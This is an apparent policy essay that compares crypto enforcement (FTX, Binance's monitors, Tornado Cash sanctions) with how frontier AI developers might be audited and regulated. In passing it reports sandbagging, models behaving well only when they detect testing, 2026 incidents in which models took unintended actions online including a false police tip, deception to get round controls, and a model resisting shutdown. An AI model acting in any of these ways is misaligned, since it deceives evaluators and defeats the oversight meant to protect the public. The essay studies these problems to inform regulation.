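Evaluators learn more about a model's abilities from its successes than from its failures. If a model writes a working cyberattack, they know it has that ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have used poor prompts or given it too few tools. It may also have failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

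A model's aims are harder still to test. If a model never misbehaves in 1,000 independent tests where it could, a standard statistical rule lets evaluators be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such situations. If the public puts it in 10 million such situations a day, that still allows up to 30,000 failures a day. Even this weak guarantee holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. A model that behaves well because it notices it is being tested would produce the same 1,000 clean results as a safe model. In a March review of Anthropic's report on an earlier model, METR (2026) raised the possibility that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the alignment tests, and Anthropic lists this problem among the limitations of its August report.

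METR's findings on research speed depend heavily on the analyst's choices. By Brinsa's account, its main analysis found that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Different assumptions about how difficult the tasks were produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. A range that wide would be unacceptable in an accountant's report of a bank's holdings.

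In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks it is premature to talk of "auditing" and "verifying" AI safety. Like Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Cotra sees no settled methods of measurement, and adds that companies do not make standardised claims that an outsider could disprove. Cotra still sees a valuable role for outside evaluators, but wants companies to publish the evidence itself so that researchers can argue about what it means and standards can develop. On that view, Anthropic's redactions do more harm than a company's usual secrecy because they slow the science that audits will need.

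Guha, Lawrence, Gailmard and colleagues (2024) reached a compatible conclusion in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, which examines whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing are feasible for AI. They argue that disclosure achieves little if regulators cannot verify what companies tell them, and that audits need agreed standards and auditors independent of the companies they audit. Those standards will take years of research, but legislators could address auditors' independence now.

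### Who chooses the auditor?

FTX chose and paid its auditor, Prager Metis, as companies nearly always do. Illinois bars financial conflicts of interest, but the developer still hires the auditor and can presumably hire a different one next year. An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests how much this matters. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the state's regulator to assign auditors to some factories at random, pay them from a common fund and re-check some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. Illinois could copy all three measures, though a model's aims are harder to re-check than a factory's pollution.

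Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw, and adds that METR has too few staff and only as much authority as Anthropic chooses to give it.

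METR's published work does not look like that of a captured auditor. In May 2026, it found that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research (METR 2026), and the October review was also unflattering. Gyges's point about authority is stronger, since Anthropic decided what METR could see and publish. An inspector with legal powers could demand the evidence and give it to officials even when the public could not have it, as bank examiners already do.

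### Shareholders as a second audience

Securities fraud law gives investors and the SEC another way to challenge what an AI company tells people. It covers anyone who sells shares, including private companies, and forbids false statements and misleading omissions about facts a reasonable investor would consider important.

The SEC has brought several cases against "AI washing", or exaggerated claims about AI. In March 2024 the investment adviser Delphia paid $225,000 for falsely claiming that its AI used clients' data to pick investments. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about its system for taking drive-through orders, which needed human help with most of them. In April 2025, while it was dropping its crypto cases, the SEC sued the founder of the shopping app Nate. He had raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed customers'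 purchases, but the SEC alleged that contract workers completed them by hand.

All three cases concerned companies that overstated what their AI could do, but the worry with a frontier developer is more often that it will understate this. The law covers both, but overstatement is much easier to prove. Investigators could find the workers behind Nate's app. A claim that severe misalignment is "very unlikely", however, is an opinion, so the SEC would generally have to show that the company did not believe it or had left out facts that undercut it.

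More frontier developers are coming under the stricter rules for companies that sell shares to the public. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have been listed for years. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, went public in June 2026. Anthropic (2026) filed on 26 October to list its shares on Nasdaq, but the registration had not yet taken effect. OpenAI has also filed, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects its shares to go on sale in 2027. Investors who buy in a registered offering can sue the company over an important false statement in the registration document without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Under the state AI laws, by contrast, only the attorney general can seek penalties for a misleading safety report, and Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits.

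About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's S-1 filing cover risks, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the filing still plays down the danger and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem.

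Even if a company disclosed the danger with complete frankness, investors would not price it properly. Someone who owns $1,000 of shares can lose at most $1,000, whether the company goes bankrupt after a failed product or after its model helps kill a million people. The share price therefore reflects the chance of a disaster that ruins the company, but it hardly reflects how many other people the disaster would hurt.

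Shareholders can, however, sue over a warning that describes a problem as possible when it has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet, which had found a flaw in its Google+ social network that exposed users' data and then told investors that its risks had not materially changed. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. If Anthropic's ability to measure alignment had already declined when the company wrote that it "may decline", its shareholders could try the same argument, and METR's doubts about the company's methods would be obvious evidence. They would usually also need to show that the share price had fallen, so the lawsuit would come after the bad news. The threat of a lawsuit gives a listed developer a reason to publish less about safety, because a plaintiff's lawyer can quote any detailed statement that turns out to be wrong.

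## Did enforcement need a collapse first, and can AI wait for one?

The harshest punishments in crypto came after bad news, as most shareholder lawsuits do. Three failures in 2022 destroyed or tied up more than $50 billion. By the end of 2023, Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, had pleaded guilty to federal crimes, and a jury had convicted the founder of FTX.

### Three failures in one year

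Terra's stablecoin, TerraUSD, relied on a second token, Luna, instead of dollars in a bank to hold its price at $1. A program let anyone swap one TerraUSD for $1 worth of new Luna. If TerraUSD slipped to 98 cents, a trader could buy it, swap it, sell the Luna and keep 2 cents. This buying was supposed to push the price back up, but it worked only while people wanted Luna. In May 2022, so many holders swapped out of TerraUSD at once that the program flooded the market with Luna. Both tokens crashed, and investors lost more than $40 billion. The design had already failed a year earlier, when TerraUSD fell below 92 cents, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York in *Crypto-Enabled Fraudster Sentenced For Orchestrating $40 Billion Fraud*. Terra's co-founder, Do Kwon, secretly arranged for a trading firm to buy millions of dollars' worth of TerraUSD, then told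 the public that the program had restored the price by itself. By 2022 the market was about nine times larger, and Kwon could not rescue TerraUSD again.

Celsius took customers' tokens, promised them a return, and invested the tokens to earn it. It advertised itself as the "safest place for your crypto" and held about $25 billion at its peak. The same office's *Founder Of Celsius Sentenced To 12 Years For Fraud And Market Manipulation* describes how Celsius also spent hundreds of millions of dollars to prop up its own token's price, sometimes using customers' deposits. On 12 June 2022, a month after Terra fell, Celsius stopped withdrawals while holding $4.7 billion of customers' assets, and it went bankrupt in July.

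FTX failed that November because its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been passing customers' deposits to his trading firm, Alameda. The Justice Department's *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years* explains that he had FTX's code changed to let Alameda withdraw practically without limit. Alameda used the money to make investments, buy property, fund political donations and repay its lenders. When customers rushed to withdraw, more than $8 billion was missing. Bloomberg's *Do Kwon Should Get 12 Years for ‘Colossal’ Crypto Fraud, US Says* (2025) reports that prosecutors argued Kwon's lies had set off a chain of crises that included FTX's collapse. Terra's collapse may have affected when FTX failed, but Bankman-Fried had been taking customers' money since 2019.

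### Before and after November 2022

Officials were already looking into two of the three companies before they collapsed. In September 2021 New Jersey ordered Celsius to stop selling its interest accounts there, and the SEC served Kwon with a subpoena. Neither step prevented the losses. Officials were also pursuing other crypto companies. In February 2022 BlockFi, a rival of Celsius, agreed to pay $100 million for selling similar accounts without registering them, and the Justice Department had been investigating Binance since 2018.

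Enforcement was also growing before FTX failed. Cornerstone Research counted 20 SEC crypto cases in 2021, 30 in 2022 and about 47 in 2023, an increase of half in the year of the collapses and slightly more than half the year after. The agencies changed more in whom they pursued and how fast they acted. Police in the Bahamas arrested Bankman-Fried a month after FTX went bankrupt. In the first half of 2023, US agencies brought cases against Kraken, Binance and Coinbase, three of the largest exchanges, whereas earlier cases had mostly targeted companies that sold a single token.

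Governments have also stopped a crypto project before it hurt anyone. In June 2019 Facebook announced Libra, a currency for its more than two billion users. Finance ministers and central bankers objected at once, and Visa, Mastercard and PayPal dropped out within months. The remaining backers gave up in January 2022 without having launched the currency, and sold its technology to Silvergate. Libra was also one reason the European Commission proposed MiCA in 2020, two years before FTX failed.

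Officials did not strictly need a collapse before acting. They could imagine what might go wrong with Libra, Facebook's proposed currency, at Facebook's scale, and they knew which company to contact. A frontier developer resembles Facebook in 2019 more than Terra because it is large, well known and easy to find. But Libra had no customers yet, and stopping a product is much harder once hundreds of millions of people use it.

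### Prison for lying, and a penalty for missing safeguards

Bankman-Fried was sentenced to 25 years in prison in March 2024 and ordered to forfeit $11 billion. Alex Mashinsky, the founder of Celsius, received 12 years in May 2025, though prosecutors had asked for 20 (Bloomberg, *Celsius Founder Mashinsky Gets 12 Years for Crypto Fraud*, 2025). Kwon received 15 years that December, three more than prosecutors had requested.

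All three went to prison for fraud. If Kwon had been honest about his stablecoin's weaknesses, investors could still have bought it and lost just as much, but he would not have committed these crimes. Prosecutors had a different case against Binance, which never collapsed. According to the Justice Department's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution*, the exchange for years let people trade after giving only an email address, and it never filed a suspicious activity report. It also caused $898 million of trades between its American users and people in Iran, in breach of US sanctions. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, had told employees it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission". He pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme, served four months in prison and received a presidential pardon in 2025.

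Zhao's crime was running a company without the safeguards the law required, but no American statute makes it a crime to run a frontier developer without adequate ones. An executive who released a dangerous model after weak tests, and described them truthfully, might face lawsuits but probably not prison. Congress could create such an offence, but a jury would need a standard about as definite as the one for anti-money-laundering programmes, which banks and exchanges have had decades to learn.

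### An examiner inside Binance

In November 2023 Binance agreed to forfeit $2.5 billion and pay a $1.8 billion fine, about $4.3 billion in all. FinCEN announced a $3.4 billion civil penalty the same day, but the agencies counted some of the same money towards one another's penalties.

Binance also accepted two monitorships. In a monitorship, a company settling a case lets in an outside examiner for a set number of years and usually pays the bill. The examiner, often a law or consulting firm, reads internal records, interviews employees, tests the company's controls and reports to the government. If the company breaks the agreement, officials may be able to extend the monitorship, collect a suspended fine or bring back the original charges. The lawmakers Casten and Meeks (2026) describe Binance's terms in a letter to the government and both monitors. Forensic Risk Alliance, a consulting firm,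 reports to the Justice Department for three years, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell to the Treasury for five. Binance could owe another $150 million if it does not comply.

Binance's two monitors, one for the Justice Department and one for the Treasury, both started in 2024. In September 2025, Bloomberg's *Binance Nears Deal to Escape Compliance Monitor Imposed by DOJ* (2025) reported talks about ending the Justice Department's requirement early. The department had already released three other companies from their monitors, according to PYMNTS's *Binance and Justice Department in Talks to End Oversight Requirement*. Weiss (2026) reports in *Senator presses DOJ and Treasury over status of Binance monitors* that critics consider monitors expensive or ineffective. But the Justice Department's monitor was still in place a year after the reported talks and is due to stay until May 2027, according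 to Daodu (2026) in *Binance Is Under Federal Investigation Over Iran Sanctions Again*.

It is unclear how much the monitors have achieved. Casten and Meeks cite press reports that $1.7 billion moved through Binance to wallets linked to Iran-backed groups during the monitorships, and that Binance suspended or fired the investigators who flagged the transfers. The reports also claim that Binance blocked many of Sullivan & Cromwell's earlier requests for information. Binance denies wrongdoing and says the firings were unrelated to the findings. Its own review traced about $126 million to Iran-linked wallets. In May 2026 the Treasury asked for employee interviews and records, according to Bloomberg's *Binance Says Treasury Sent Letter Over Monitorship of Exchange* (2026). Prosecutors were investigating by September but had filed no charges against the exchange. A monitor can only report a problem,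 so the arrangement depends on officials willing to act on its reports.

Monitorships could still be useful for AI because they can follow a fairly small offence. For example, if a developer settled a case over a misleading safety statement, the government could insist on an examiner with access to the developer's internal tests. Unlike Amodei's plan for evaluators inside developers, this would not need a new law.

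### What customers got back

| | Loss | What customers or investors recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Terra | More than $40 billion | About 1 per cent, on the bankruptcy's highest estimate |
| Celsius | $4.7 billion locked in | About 65 per cent of claims by late 2025 |
| FTX | More than $8 billion | About 118 per cent for most creditors under the court-approved plan, at November 2022 prices |

FTX's creditors did well because much of the stolen money had bought assets that the estate could sell, including a stake in Anthropic, and those assets rose in value. The 118 per cent payout includes interest, but it was worth less than it seems because bitcoin's price had risen more than fivefold by the time the estate paid. Terra's investors got almost nothing because the value of their tokens had disappeared rather than passing to someone who could return it.

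Customers can avoid losses even after a theft if the company is rich enough to replace what was stolen. North Korean hackers stole more than $6 billion from Binance in October 2026, according to the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist* reports that Binance has replaced all the stolen assets. But the FBI had seized only about a fifth of the money, and North Korea can spend the rest on weapons.

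### Which AI harms could money repair?

Courts can already assign a dollar value to some harms from AI. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 a book, because it had downloaded their work from pirate sites. A developer could similarly pay for a customer's deleted files, a fraud its model carried out, or the cleanup after a cyberattack. These cases resemble FTX because the victims have a measurable loss and the defendant has money.

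Money helps less when people are hurt. A court can award damages to a bereaved family, but the payment doesn't repair the harm. If many people die, the developer can't even pay. The US Department of Transportation values a prevented death at about $13 million when it weighs the costs of safety rules. At that value, a million deaths come to $13 trillion, or 260 years of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

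Thieves who stole a model's weights could copy them indefinitely and use the model for years, so compensating the developer for a loss of perhaps a few billion dollars would not undo the harm. Loss of control could be worse, because if the model kept people from shutting it down, there might be no working court to hear the case. The fourth condition, that someone can repair the harm afterwards, therefore holds for many everyday AI harms but fails for the ones that frontier laws mainly address.

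### Did the incidents of 2026 serve as warnings?

Companies and governments can learn from smaller failures instead of waiting for a catastrophe, and several such failures occurred in 2026. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the changes that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release.

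On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. One model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune reported that the tip had gone to spam and that the police called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

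These incidents were enough of a warning that the two companies stopped valuable work and changed their procedures, even though nobody had been seriously hurt. They had much less effect on the law. Amodei published his proposals for legislation in November, but Congress had passed nothing in response by early December. The companies can also drop their new procedures at any time.

State laws may not require developers to report the next warning of this kind. Most of the incidents that California's SB 53 covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already begun. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The false police tip would probably not have qualified. Aviation regulators learn much from near misses, and a law that required AI developers to report theirs confidentially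 would give AI regulators a similar source of information.

### Ten minutes of revenue

From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026. At that rate, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes.

Suppose a new model would raise that revenue by 1 per cent, or about $1.4 million a day. A developer that skipped its transparency report to launch one day early would gain more revenue than the full fine would take, before counting the costs of running the model. Bad publicity and the risk of further lawsuits may deter a large company more than the fine does.

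The SEC's 2023 lawsuit alleged that Binance earned at least $11.6 billion in revenue between June 2018 and July 2021, or roughly $300 million a month. At that rate, its $4.3 billion penalty was about 14 months of revenue, which for OpenAI would be $58 billion. The EU's maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models comes closer to this than New York's does. It is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, which for OpenAI would be $1.5 billion, or 11 days of revenue.

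Even a $4.3 billion penalty might not have deterred Binance if it had thought it would probably escape punishment. The Justice Department put its profit from American users at more than $1.6 billion. If that was all Binance stood to gain, breaking the law was profitable on average as long as the chance of punishment was below about 37 per cent (1.6 divided by 4.3). American customers had also helped Binance become the world's largest exchange, a position it kept after the settlement, so its total gain and the break-even chance were probably higher.

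### Punish afterwards or act first?

The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares making companies pay for harm afterwards with regulating them beforehand, on four points. Making companies pay afterwards works well when they understand their own risks better than officials do, and it is cheap to run because courts deal only with cases where something went wrong. It works badly when a company can't pay for all the harm it causes, or when victims may never identify who hurt them.

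The first two points favour patience. Developers know their models better than any agency does, and early guesses about danger can be badly wrong. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a language model that is tiny by today's standards, because it feared misuse. It released the model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. A law requiring a licence for every model of that size would now cover programs that run on a phone. Judges can wait until the facts are known, and a bad verdict does less damage than a bad rule because it binds fewer companies.

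Shavell's other two points favour acting early on the worst risks, such as an AI-assisted pandemic, where both problems would arise. Courts are also slow. Kwon was sentenced three and a half years after Terra collapsed, and frontier developers release several generations of models in that time. The threat of prison doesn't depend on a company's wealth, but it won't deter someone who sincerely believes the model is safe.

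One way to reduce the guesswork is to agree on a response before anyone knows which danger will appear. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) borrows this idea from the bank rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, which require banks that take more risk to hold more capital. Mehta's scheme covers models that developers use internally. Developers and outside testers would report dangerous abilities, security breaches and signs of lost control to a government clearinghouse, which would pass each report to a group of specialists with a prepared plan, such as cutting a model off from a network.

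Mehta would also have riskier models face stricter controls automatically. One of the scheme's three scores multiplies a model's training compute by its autonomy and its reach, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If a developer connected a model to many more systems and its reach rose from 0.1 to 0.5, its score would rise fivefold, and the developer might have to isolate it or pay for an independent audit. Mehta presents these scores as estimates, and choosing between 0.1 and 0.5 would take a lot of judgement. Bank regulators also rely on estimated risk scores, but they can compare them with decades of actual losses, and AI regulators have no such record.

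The reporting half looks more practical, because a breach report is useful even if nobody can score the breach precisely. Mehta notes that neither the Bureau of Industry and Security nor the Center for AI Standards and Innovation can compel developers to report incidents, and proposes starting with a voluntary pilot. Congress could give one of them the power to require reports without first deciding how dangerous a model has to be before the government may stop it.

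## What happens when the activity moves abroad or becomes software that nobody runs?

A law that requires companies to report incidents does not bind a company in another country, and it binds nobody if the software runs without a company. Crypto businesses escaped regulators in both ways.

### China closes its bitcoin mines

Bitcoin miners are computers that compete to add the next batch of transactions to the ledger, and the owner of the winning computer earns new bitcoins. Chinese authorities began closing the country's mines in the spring of 2021 and banned mining that September, Forkast reports. China's share of the world's mining had already been falling for a year, according to The Block's *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded*. It fell from about 65 per cent in April 2020 to 46 per cent in April 2021, according to University of Cambridge figures.

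The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) shows that China's reported share of mining was practically zero in July and August 2021. The network's total computing power hit its low on 27 June but had almost fully recovered by late December, largely because miners had moved abroad. The American share rose from 22 per cent in June to 35 per cent in August. Many other miners went to Kazakhstan, which soon suffered power cuts, raised its taxes on mining and began to close unregistered mines.

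In September China's reported share jumped back to 22 per cent. The Cambridge researchers doubted that anyone could have rebuilt so many mines in a month. Their data rely on the locations reported by mining pools (groups of miners who share the work and the rewards), and miners can disguise where they are. Many Chinese miners had probably kept working in secret through the summer, so neither the zero nor the jump is reliable. Mining in China certainly continued. The mining company Luxor estimated that China had 14 per cent of the world total four years after the ban, behind only the United States and Russia, according to Bitcoin News.

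China's ban on crypto mining probably helped cut the country's share by more than half, but it barely changed the world total. A government worried about speculation and electricity use at home still gains something when miners leave, but it gains very little protection from an AI-assisted pandemic when a reckless developer leaves, because the disease can cross the border.

### Exchanges with American customers and no American licence

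An exchange can move abroad and keep its customers, because they need only its website. Binance said in 2019 that it would stop serving Americans on its main exchange. According to the CFTC, the company's own documents showed that people in the United States still held about 16 per cent of its accounts in August 2020. The agency alleged that Binance's staff told valuable American customers to disguise their location with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes internet traffic through another country, or to open accounts in the names of shell companies. BitMEX, a derivatives exchange registered in the Seychelles, paid $100 million in 2021 to settle US government claims that it had served American customers illegally.

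The United States took years to catch up with both companies, but it did. Their American customers gave US agencies a legal basis for acting, and few founders of large companies want to avoid American banks and airports for the rest of their lives. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, lived in the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, but he flew to Seattle to plead guilty.

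The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, instead tried to leave exchanges fewer places to avoid regulation. In 2019 it extended the travel rule, which makes firms share customer details, to crypto transfers. FATF cannot fine a country that ignores its standards, but it can put the country on a public "grey list", which makes foreign banks warier of doing business there. The United Arab Emirates was on that list from March 2022 to February 2024, and Dubai set up a crypto regulator in the month the country was listed.

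In 2025, FATF found that 85 of 117 jurisdictions had passed a travel-rule law, but that count doesn't show how well the laws are enforced. FATF rated only 40 of 138 jurisdictions as largely compliant with its crypto standards as a whole. Even when an exchange follows the rule, the exchange at the other end of a transfer may have no duty to reply.

Private wallets remain a bigger gap, which the EU has tried to narrow. Since the end of 2024, EU exchanges have had to check that a customer controls a private wallet before moving more than €1,000 between it and the customer's account. The check covers only that transfer, and the customer can then send the tokens on to a stranger.

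AI has no equivalent of FATF's grey list, and one might not work. FATF can pressure small financial centres because they need the banks of large countries. China has its own advanced AI developers, and it would be much harder to pressure.

### What could a frontier developer take abroad?

A bitcoin mining machine weighs about 15 kilograms and works anywhere with cheap electricity and an internet connection, so a miner can ship a whole business in containers. Moving a frontier developer would be much harder, though some parts of the company could leave quickly.

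If a frontier AI developer moved abroad, its data centres would mostly stay behind. It could move 4,000 servers, but it would have to leave the building, the cooling and a 45-megawatt power connection, and a new connection of that size can take years to get. It could instead build its next data centre abroad, if the United States let it export the chips.

Staff can move abroad, but many would refuse to, and the US can still restrict what its citizens do there. In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred American citizens and residents from helping China's advanced chip factories without a licence, and equipment makers pulled their American staff out within days. Smaller AI companies have relocated successfully. In 2025, for example, the start-up behind Manus, an AI agent, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore. It had built its product on other companies' models, including Anthropic's,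 so it had no training clusters to leave behind.

Sending the weights of a 700-gigabyte model abroad takes less than ten minutes over a fast commercial connection of 10 gigabits a second. No general US export rule has restricted such transfers since the repeal of November 2026.

If a developer moved abroad, its customers would stay behind, and their government could threaten to block its access to them. In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop handling Italians' data, after DeepSeek replied that European law did not apply to it. The app disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had also published its models' weights, so Italians could still download the models and run them on their own computers.

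Regulators are less likely to lose control of a developer that sells access to a hosted model than of a crypto exchange, because the developer depends on equipment that is hard to move and values its customers more than lenient regulation in a place like the Seychelles. Moving abroad is a much smaller problem for AI enforcement than publishing the weights.

### A program that its authors cannot switch off

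Tornado Cash is the closest thing in crypto to a published AI model. It is a mixer, a program that hides where tokens came from, and its developers put it on the Ethereum blockchain in 2019. Every payment on Ethereum is public, so anyone who knows your address can see what you own and whom you pay.

Suppose someone wants to move 100 Ether privately. They send it to a program that pools deposits of exactly 100 Ether, along with a code computed from a secret number that they keep. Later they send the program a mathematical proof that they know the secret behind one of the deposits, without revealing which one, and the program pays 100 Ether to a new address. Since all the deposits are the same size, the amount doesn't identify the depositor. An onlooker has a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing whose money came out if the pool holds 1,000 people's deposits, but can be certain if it holds only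 one person's.

A new address has no Ether to pay the network's fee for the withdrawal, and topping it up from an old wallet would reveal the link between the two. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) describes how third parties called relayers submit the withdrawal and pay the fee in return for a small cut.

In 2020 the developers permanently gave up their power to change or remove the pools, in a procedure with more than 1,100 participants. People still controlled other parts, including the website most people used and a registry of relayers.

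Some users had good reasons for wanting privacy. One American wanted to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers, and another had learned that somebody linked his crypto to his home address. North Korean hackers used the same pools to launder stolen tokens.

### Can a state sanction a program?

On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned the crypto mixer Tornado Cash, which made it illegal for Americans to use. The Treasury said that people had laundered more than $7 billion through the mixer, but that was roughly all the money that had ever passed through it, including honest users' money. Six users sued the Treasury.

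The Treasury had relied on a 1977 law that lets the president block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that the unchangeable pools were not property. Judge Don Willett reasoned that property has to be something a person can own, and that an owner can normally keep other people out. Nobody could keep anyone out of the pools, and even the North Koreans could still withdraw their money while the sanctions were in force.

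The Treasury pointed to its own regulations, which define property to include contracts and services "of any nature". Willett answered that everything on the regulations' list was something a person could own, and that the pools were neither contracts nor services. He treated programs differently if their developers could still change or disconnect them, and suggested that Congress might update the law.

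The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list on 21 March 2025. Its explanation, quoted in Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*, mentions "novel legal and policy issues" but does not concede that the sanctions were unlawful. One founder, Roman Semenov, stayed on the list, according to *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash* by the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group for DeFi.

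The ruling would probably not protect an open-weight model. Developers who publish weights usually attach a licence and claim rights over them, and each copy is on a computer that somebody owns. Sanctions on a model would more likely fail because of the exemption for "informational materials".

### Most users left, but thieves did not

The sanctions on Tornado Cash worked much better than the technology seemed to allow. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, followed the service's pools on Ethereum until the end of 2023. Average weekly deposits fell from 1,184 to 307, and withdrawals fell by a similar proportion. Cristodaro and colleagues found that use on three blockchains dropped by more than 90 per cent within a month. Their estimate of earlier use was much higher, which may explain some of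 the difference. They also found no revival in the three months after the Treasury lifted the sanctions.

The two studies differ on how much money remained in the pools. Brownworth and colleagues found that deposits recovered to their old level or higher in every pool except the largest. Cristodaro and colleagues report that the Ethereum pools lost more than two-thirds of their value within 18 months. The difference matters because a mixer hides its users less well as its pools empty.

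Use of Tornado Cash fell because the program still depended on people. The main websites went offline, and some exchanges blocked transfers linked to its pools. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) reports that Ethermine, which had processed more Tornado Cash transactions than any other Ethereum miner, stopped processing them.

Since Ethereum changed its design a month after the sanctions, specialists called builders have assembled most batches of transactions. Twelve builders accounted for about 79 per cent of the batches that Brownworth and colleagues studied. In August 2023 a trial court upheld the sanctions, and some large builders then began to leave out Tornado Cash transactions. Two other builders produced more than half of the batches that still included them. These batches tended to earn lower fees, so Brownworth and colleagues think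 that the builders who kept including the transactions did so out of principle. Because a transaction needs only one willing builder, users typically waited just a few seconds longer.

Honest users probably made up a large share of those who left, since they had the most to lose by breaking the law, which thieves had already broken. In November 2026, a hacker who had stolen $270 million two months earlier began moving tens of millions of dollars through Tornado Cash (Barrington, 2026, *A Hacker Who Stole $270 Million Is Moving It Into Tornado Cash*).

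### Two developers in court

Prosecutors could not switch off the program, so they charged the people who wrote it. One of them, Roman Storm, went on trial in New York in July 2025. The DeFi Education Fund's *U.S. v. Storm* (2026) summarises both sides' arguments. Prosecutors argued that Storm and his co-founders kept running and promoting the service after they knew criminals were using it, and made more than $12 million from it. Storm's lawyers replied that he had no agreement with any criminal and no control over what people did with the pools.

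The jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison, but could not agree on the more serious charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. Judge Katherine Polk Failla has set a retrial on those charges for 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). As of late August, she had not decided whether to acquit him despite the verdict. His lawyers have pointed her to a recent Supreme Court decision that the internet provider Cox was not responsible for customers who used its service to pirate music.

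A Dutch court was harsher with Alexey Pertsev, another of the developers, convicting him of money laundering in May 2024 and sentencing him to 64 months in prison. The judges found that he had "consciously accepted the significant chance" that people were depositing the proceeds of crime, according to a translation quoted in Blockworks' *Alexey Pertsev found guilty of money laundering, faces 64 months in prison*. He left detention in early 2025 to prepare his appeal, which still had no date by mid-2026 and may not be heard until 2027. The DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?* reports his lawyer's argument that if nobody can change the program, its author could be responsible forever for what strangers do with it.

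That argument is stronger for the pools than for the website and the relayer system, which the developers could have changed. Developers' control over a mixer also affects whether arresting them stops it. The developers of another mixer, Samourai Wallet, ran a central server that coordinated the mixing, which stopped when the authorities arrested them and seized their servers in 2024. Tornado Cash still works, although the prosecutions of its developers may discourage programmers from building another mixer.

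### A model needs only a computer

Nobody can recall a published model either, and it has fewer weak points than Tornado Cash. A mixer needs a live network, someone to process each transaction, and a crowd of other users to hide among. Pressure on any of these makes it slower or less private for everyone. A downloaded model needs only a suitable computer and electricity. It works just as well however few people use it, and a criminal who uses it does not have to cash anything out afterwards.

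A ban modelled on the Tornado Cash sanctions would therefore work differently on AI. Companies and cautious people would stop using the banned model, probably quite fast, but their leaving would not make it less useful to people who ignored the ban.

An open-weight model weakens mainly with age, because nobody has to update it and newer models overtake it. But years later it can still provide any dangerous help it could provide on the day of release.

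Open weights also have large benefits. A hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. Researchers can study how the model works inside, which they can rarely do with a hosted one. Small companies can adapt a model cheaply without the risk that its developer will raise the price or withdraw it. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 overnight in June 2026, but a letter from a minister could not cut off a model running on their own machines.

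In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, advised against restricting open weights at that time. It considered how much risk they added to that already posed by hosted models and the internet, and found too little evidence to justify limits. It did not rule out restrictions on later models.

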